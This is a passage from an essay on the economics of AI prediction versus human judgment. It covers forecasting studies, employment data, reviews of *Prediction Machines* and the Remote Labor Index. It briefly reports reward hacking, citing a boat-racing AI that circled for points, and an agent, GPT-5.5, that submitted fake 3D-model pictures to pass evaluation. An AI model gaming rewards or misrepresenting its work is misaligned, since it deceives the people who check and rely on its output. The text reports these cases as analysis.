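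Byun and Wilder tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark with 7,383 human forecasts, and on 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the experiments. Adding the AI's forecasts to recalibrated human ones made no measurable difference on ForecastBench and reduced the mean squared error on the experiments by less than 3%. Byun and Wilder also prompted the models to use contrarian reasoning or to correct likely human errors. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, where the error fell by about 6%.

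We can learn very little from these results about the value of judgment, because the people contributed forecasts and the payoffs are known in the model. The results bear on the essay's other claim, that human prediction loses value as machines improve. A person who makes the same errors as a machine adds little to its forecasts, but may still be the only one who knows how much each outcome matters. Requiring a guaranteed gain is a strict test, and someone content with a likely gain would use the AI more often. Newer models may also make different errors from GPT-5's.

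People may do worse than the rational person in this model. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) examines people who treat an AI's advice as independent evidence when it draws on information they already have. A doctor might count the same blood test twice, once directly and once through the AI's diagnosis. When the overlap is large enough, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse. If AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, then in the model it eventually becomes better to leave the decision to the machine alone.

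Bryan and Gans (2026) argue in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* that the most accurate model generally isn't the most valuable one, because people combine its predictions with their own checks and analysis. A model trained to do better on the cases people find hard could be worth more to them than one with a higher average score.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records come closer to showing what employers will pay for. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could help with.

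From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment didn't fall. The decline came mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, with no sign that they dismissed more.

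Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for workers over 40. This resembles Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's distinction between automating a decision and helping someone make it.

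One possible explanation is that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books and complements knowledge they gain from experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained from experience, even after allowing for differences in education. But experience isn't the same as judgment. An engineer who knows from experience which design will crack is making a prediction, and a newly qualified engineer may be just as able to decide how much safety is worth.

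If judgment were becoming more valuable, one might expect experienced workers' pay to rise in exposed jobs. The evidence is mixed. Starting pay for older new hires rose slightly faster in exposed jobs, but pay for workers who stayed with their employer rose more slowly. Both differences were small compared with the change in employment. The data also cover only base pay, leaving out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

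Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap between the most and least exposed young workers. It falls from 18 percentage points to 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Employment in the two groups had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT appeared. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was only about 2 points in a national survey, compared with 13 in the ADP data. But AI remains a plausible cause, because interest rates explain little of the gap and it kept growing after rates peaked.

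If companies keep hiring fewer young people, fewer workers will gain the experience that employers now seem to want. Experienced workers could then become more expensive because they are scarcer, even if cheap prediction has not raised the demand for judgment.

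## How the essay was received and became Prediction Machines

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb took 17 months to turn the essay into the book *Prediction Machines*. On 23 November 2016, six days after the essay appeared, Gans announced a much longer version, "Managing the Machines", in the Digitopoly post *Falling Costs*. He also announced a paper he had written with Christian Catalini on the blockchain, the shared ledger behind Bitcoin. Like the essay, that paper analyses a new technology in terms of what it makes cheaper, in this case verification.

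Three more articles followed on HBR.org: one on the US government's AI strategy (21 December 2016), one on releasing learning machines (28 March 2017) and one on reward function engineering (26 July 2017). On 13 and 14 September 2017, economists met in Toronto for what Gans called the first "fully fledged" conference on the economics of AI. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was there to comment on a paper by Colin Camerer, but according to Digitopoly he spent much of his time discussing whether AI would replace humans. *Prediction Machines* came out in April 2018, the conference volume in May 2019, and an updated edition of the book in 2022.

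### A footnote in a White House report

*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a report by the Executive Office of the President, cited the essay within five weeks of its publication. The White House released the report on 20 December. Gans wrote on his blog, Digitopoly, that it "cites some posts on this blog". The report's reference list contains only one work by the three economists, the HBR.org version of the essay. Gans had also posted the essay on Digitopoly, which probably explains his remark.

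The President's Council of Economic Advisers cited the essay in a forecast of the jobs AI would create. The advisers expected work in four areas: using AI, developing it, supervising it and adapting society to it. Supervisors would monitor, license and repair AI systems, and step in when a case raised moral questions. The citation supports their claim that as machines get better at practical predictions, human judgment will gain value "because it will be the preferred way to resolve competing priorities".

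The essay gives a different reason, which is that cheap prediction would lead people to make more decisions and therefore need more judgment. The advisers assumed, without arguing for it, that people would want a human to settle conflicts between priorities. They also didn't expect judgment to protect everyone. In the same report, they estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million existing US jobs.

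### Ship then shop

The essay describes people gradually using more prediction as it gets cheaper. The book adds that a gradual improvement in prediction can also suddenly change how a company does business. Agrawal explains the book's main example in McKinsey Quarterly's *The economics of artificial intelligence*. He and his co-authors bought about one in 20 of the items Amazon recommended to them. They then imagined the recommendations becoming steadily more accurate. At first Amazon would just sell more, but at some point it would predict what people want well enough to ship goods before anyone ordered them. Customers would keep what they wanted and send back the rest.

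Agrawal gives two reasons why Amazon might want to ship goods before customers order them. Amazon would reach customers before they bought from a competitor, and an undecided customer might keep something that had already arrived. The drawback is the cost of returns.

A made-up example shows why the change would be sudden. Suppose Amazon makes $10 on each item a customer keeps and loses $5 on each return. Shipping without an order makes money only if customers keep more than a third of what arrives. If they keep one item in 20, Amazon loses an average of $4.25 per item, and if they keep one in five, it loses $2. Below the one-third threshold, better predictions improve only the recommendations. The actual threshold would be higher because customers would have ordered some of the goods anyway. If Amazon would have sold them half the items they keep anyway, customers have to keep more than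 half of what arrives for Amazon to gain anything.

The book generalises this into a test for executives, which the management magazine strategy+business describes in its review, *When prediction gets cheap*. AI becomes a matter of strategy when a company faces a trade-off that less uncertainty would resolve, and an AI tool can reduce that uncertainty enough. The review also mentions that Amazon obtained a patent on a similar idea in 2013.

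Gans has since told UX Magazine that prediction isn't the main obstacle. He said there are probably many products Amazon could already send with some confidence, but it would have to overhaul its whole logistical system to benefit. Customers may not want the service either. Amazon has tried buttons that reorder a product when pressed. Gans also points to the very rich, who don't always pay someone else to do all their shopping, though they can. The radio knob is a good way to find business models that better prediction would allow, but it doesn't account for the cost of the change.

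### Two reviews and a correction

Theodore Kinni, reviewing *Prediction Machines* for strategy+business, called it "one of the must-reads on the topic" and thought its central idea extremely useful to executives trying to work out what AI meant for them. He also found the book reassuring about jobs. It lists at least five roles that radiologists would keep, including choosing which image to take, interpreting the machine's output and sometimes overruling it. Neither this list nor the economists' later count of radiologists' tasks can show how many radiologists hospitals will employ.

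Peter McCluskey was much less impressed. In *Prediction Machines*, a 2019 post on his blog Bayesian Investor, he complained that the three economists had written rather little about the economics that general readers need, and a lot about subjects on which they had limited expertise. He thought their advice to business "often borders on common sense". He also found some of their forecasts about jobs odd, such as people riding in self-driving trucks to prevent theft, when the trucks would already carry cameras good enough to identify a thief. He thought they gave no clear reason for dismissing the possibility that people would become as unemployable as horses.

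McCluskey expected the distinction between prediction and judgment to work rather well in the near term. But he thought that many decades later, machines could take over most judgment by predicting what a person would say after analysing a situation carefully. This is his most important criticism, and it is close to the objection that a reader had posted under the original essay. It didn't take many decades for AI developers to start using a crude version of this method. They train one model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use its predictions to score another model's answers. The people whose preferences they collect often decide quickly, so this is still some way from predicting careful analysis.

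Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb later revised their view of how quickly AI would bring change. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Avi Goldfarb on AI and Predictive Analytics*, an interview recorded on 31 October 2022, Goldfarb said they had expected rapid change after 2018 and again when the pandemic moved so much work online, but had not seen it. They explained the delay by comparing AI with electricity, whose importance was clear in the 1880s but which didn't reach the typical American factory until the 1920s. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left their machines crowded around it. The large gains came when factories spread the machines out in the order of production. *Power and Prediction*, published in November 2022, argues that organisations must likewise redesign themselves around AI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022), in *From prediction to transformation*,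 add that authority to decide will move to wherever judgment is still needed. The comparison with electricity explains the delay well, but it would explain a delay of almost any length, so a manager can't use it to decide when to act. Goldfarb later told the Rotman School of Management that most companies were still doing what they had always done and trying to do it a little better.

### Is generative AI only prediction?

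ChatGPT came out two weeks after *Power and Prediction* and raised a more basic doubt about the authors' account of AI. In their 2018 book, they had written that current AI "provides the tools for prediction and little else". In their 2019 article, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that machine learning had improved "one particular aspect of intelligence" and was not a general intelligence that could replace people in every kind of thinking. That reasonably described systems that recognised tumours or forecast demand, but it less obviously describes a system that writes essays and computer programs.

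The three economists kept to their view in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*, which Harvard Business Review put online on 18 November 2024. They argued that tools that write and draw are prediction engines too, and that companies still need good data and human judgment to use them. In a passage that Slashdot reposted, they returned to their old comparison with arithmetic. They wrote that photographers don't think of a computer as an arithmetic machine, but that it helps them to know that it follows instructions strictly and that imprecise instructions lead to wrong results. Gans has since conceded to UX Magazine that prediction handled language "beyond anyone's wildest expectations", but he maintains that it is "still prediction".

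This is a largely accurate account of how developers build language models. They first train a model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token. To write, the model computes how likely each possible token is to come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Later stages of training fit the description less well. Developers have the model attempt tasks and reward the answers that people prefer or that pass a check, such as a program that runs correctly. The model then learns to produce whatever scores well, like the AI that went round in circles in the boat-racing game, rather than to predict what someone would have written.

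We can't tell what a model can do from how developers train it. Predicting the next word of a shopping list takes little skill, but someone who could always predict the next line of a correct proof could prove theorems. The comparison with arithmetic is a reason not to say "just", as the article's title does. A chess computer does nothing but arithmetic, and we can't judge from that how well it plays. Nor can we judge the essay's digital cameras by the fact that they use arithmetic.

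The claim has economic content only if it means, more narrowly, that machines supply missing information and people decide what to do with it. Goldfarb defended this version in his Technology Policy Institute interview by discussing news stories that Amazon had let a machine fire warehouse workers whose productivity scores were too low. He said the stories were inaccurate, but argued that even if they had been true, the machine would not have made the decision. Somebody at headquarters would have built a tool to measure productivity and chosen the score below which people lost their jobs.

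Goldfarb is right about who would be responsible. But in his example, one person's judgment at headquarters replaces that of managers in every warehouse, so the company needs less human judgment than before. He also limited the claim to prediction machines and excluded artificial general intelligence, so it matters which of the two a modern system resembles.

### A test on freelance work

The Remote Labor Index gives some evidence. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the company Scale AI collected freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The index has 240 projects, and the median one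 took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026.

Part of the increase by mid-2026 probably came from the software around the models. The researchers had added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for improvement. The later models also had generous limits of 24 hours and $50 or $150 a project, though even $150 is a low price for work that takes a professional more than a day.

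An agent that succeeds on one of these projects does much more than supply information for somebody else's decision. A freelance designer makes many small choices about colour, layout and what to leave out, and clients pay for those choices as well as for the drawing. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb could reply that the agent is predicting what the client would like. That is a fair use of their definition, but it counts most of the designer's judgment as prediction, which machines make cheap. The client still uses judgment to write the brief and to accept or reject the work.

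Checking whether the work was acceptable was still difficult to automate in mid-2026. 新智元 reports that when the researchers tried replacing the human evaluators with AI ones, the AI evaluators overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the model itself. So the economists were closer to right in expecting that people would still be needed to decide how to use the output than in describing the output. But checking whether a 3D model matches its picture is a matter of fact, not judgment in their strict sense.

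### AI as a genius and as an adviser

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have themselves begun to model AI as a worker. In *Genius on Demand* (2025), they consider what would happen to other workers if companies could hire as many artificial geniuses as they liked. They imagine questions arranged along a line from 0 to 1, with a known answer only at the midpoint. A routine worker extrapolates from that answer, so the work becomes less reliable with distance *d* from the midpoint. It is worth 1 − *d*/*q* up to a distance of *q*, and nothing beyond that. A genius can work out an exact answer to any question, but the effort grows with the square of the distance, which leaves a value of 1 − η*d*².

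The table gives the values for *q* = 0.25 and η = 2. It also includes an AI genius with η = 3, which finds unfamiliar questions harder than a human genius does.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If there are only a few human geniuses and no AI, a manager should give them questions at a distance of about 0.25, where routine workers have just become useless and a genius adds the most. When AI geniuses arrive, the manager at first gives them the same kind of question and moves the human geniuses to the most unfamiliar ones, where their lead over the AI is largest. In the long run, the manager also reconsiders who should handle the routine questions. The AI genius in the table outperforms the routine worker at every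 distance, so enough AI geniuses would leave no routine work for people. Agrawal and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that AI may displace routine workers completely if it becomes nearly as efficient as a human genius.

This is much less reassuring about human jobs than the essay was. The model also has no place for judgment in the strict sense, because everyone already knows what a correct answer is worth. The only people it leaves a role for are a few geniuses and the manager, who has to recognise how unfamiliar a question is. An answer that nobody had before is still information that somebody lacked. Even a genius's work therefore counts as prediction under the economists' definition, which is no longer much help in identifying what a machine can't do.

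Agrawal and Gans expect organisations to be slow to benefit even from AI of this kind. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes their warning that its solutions may be "persuasive on paper but fail in production", and that companies will therefore have to run pilots, audits and experiments. On this point, the argument of *Power and Prediction* still holds despite the change in what AI can do.

Gans's textbook, *The Microeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, stays closer to the original essay. In *Book review*, the economist Kasy (2026) explains that the textbook treats AI as a source of signals about an unknown state of the world, which a human decision-maker uses to choose better. One consequence is that better information can replace insurance, because someone who knows that a flood is coming can move the furniture. Kasy praises the book as an excellent introduction to how microeconomists think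 about AI, but he has two reservations.

Machine learning researchers specify an objective, a set of possible actions and the available information, and then build an algorithm that chooses an action. Kasy therefore describes AI algorithms as automated decision-makers, typically with no human involved. This is true of how researchers set up the mathematics, but a company can still treat the algorithm's choice as advice. A bank can use the same model to show an employee a fraud score or to block the card automatically. Whether AI predicts or decides therefore depends partly on the company that uses it, and a company has good reason to leave out the employee when that is cheaper and no less accurate.

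Kasy welcomes the attention Gans gives to judgment, but his other reservation is that he thinks the book says too little about conflicts between people. Social media companies typically design their algorithms to maximise engagement and advertising revenue, which may harm users' mental health and democracy. Kasy doesn't think better judgment by the engineers would solve this, because the algorithms are designed to serve the company's objectives and not the public's. Acemoglu had made a similar complaint to Gans. The omission is serious in a theory of how much judgment is worth, since an engineer's judgment can be worth a great deal to an employer and still be bad for everyone else.
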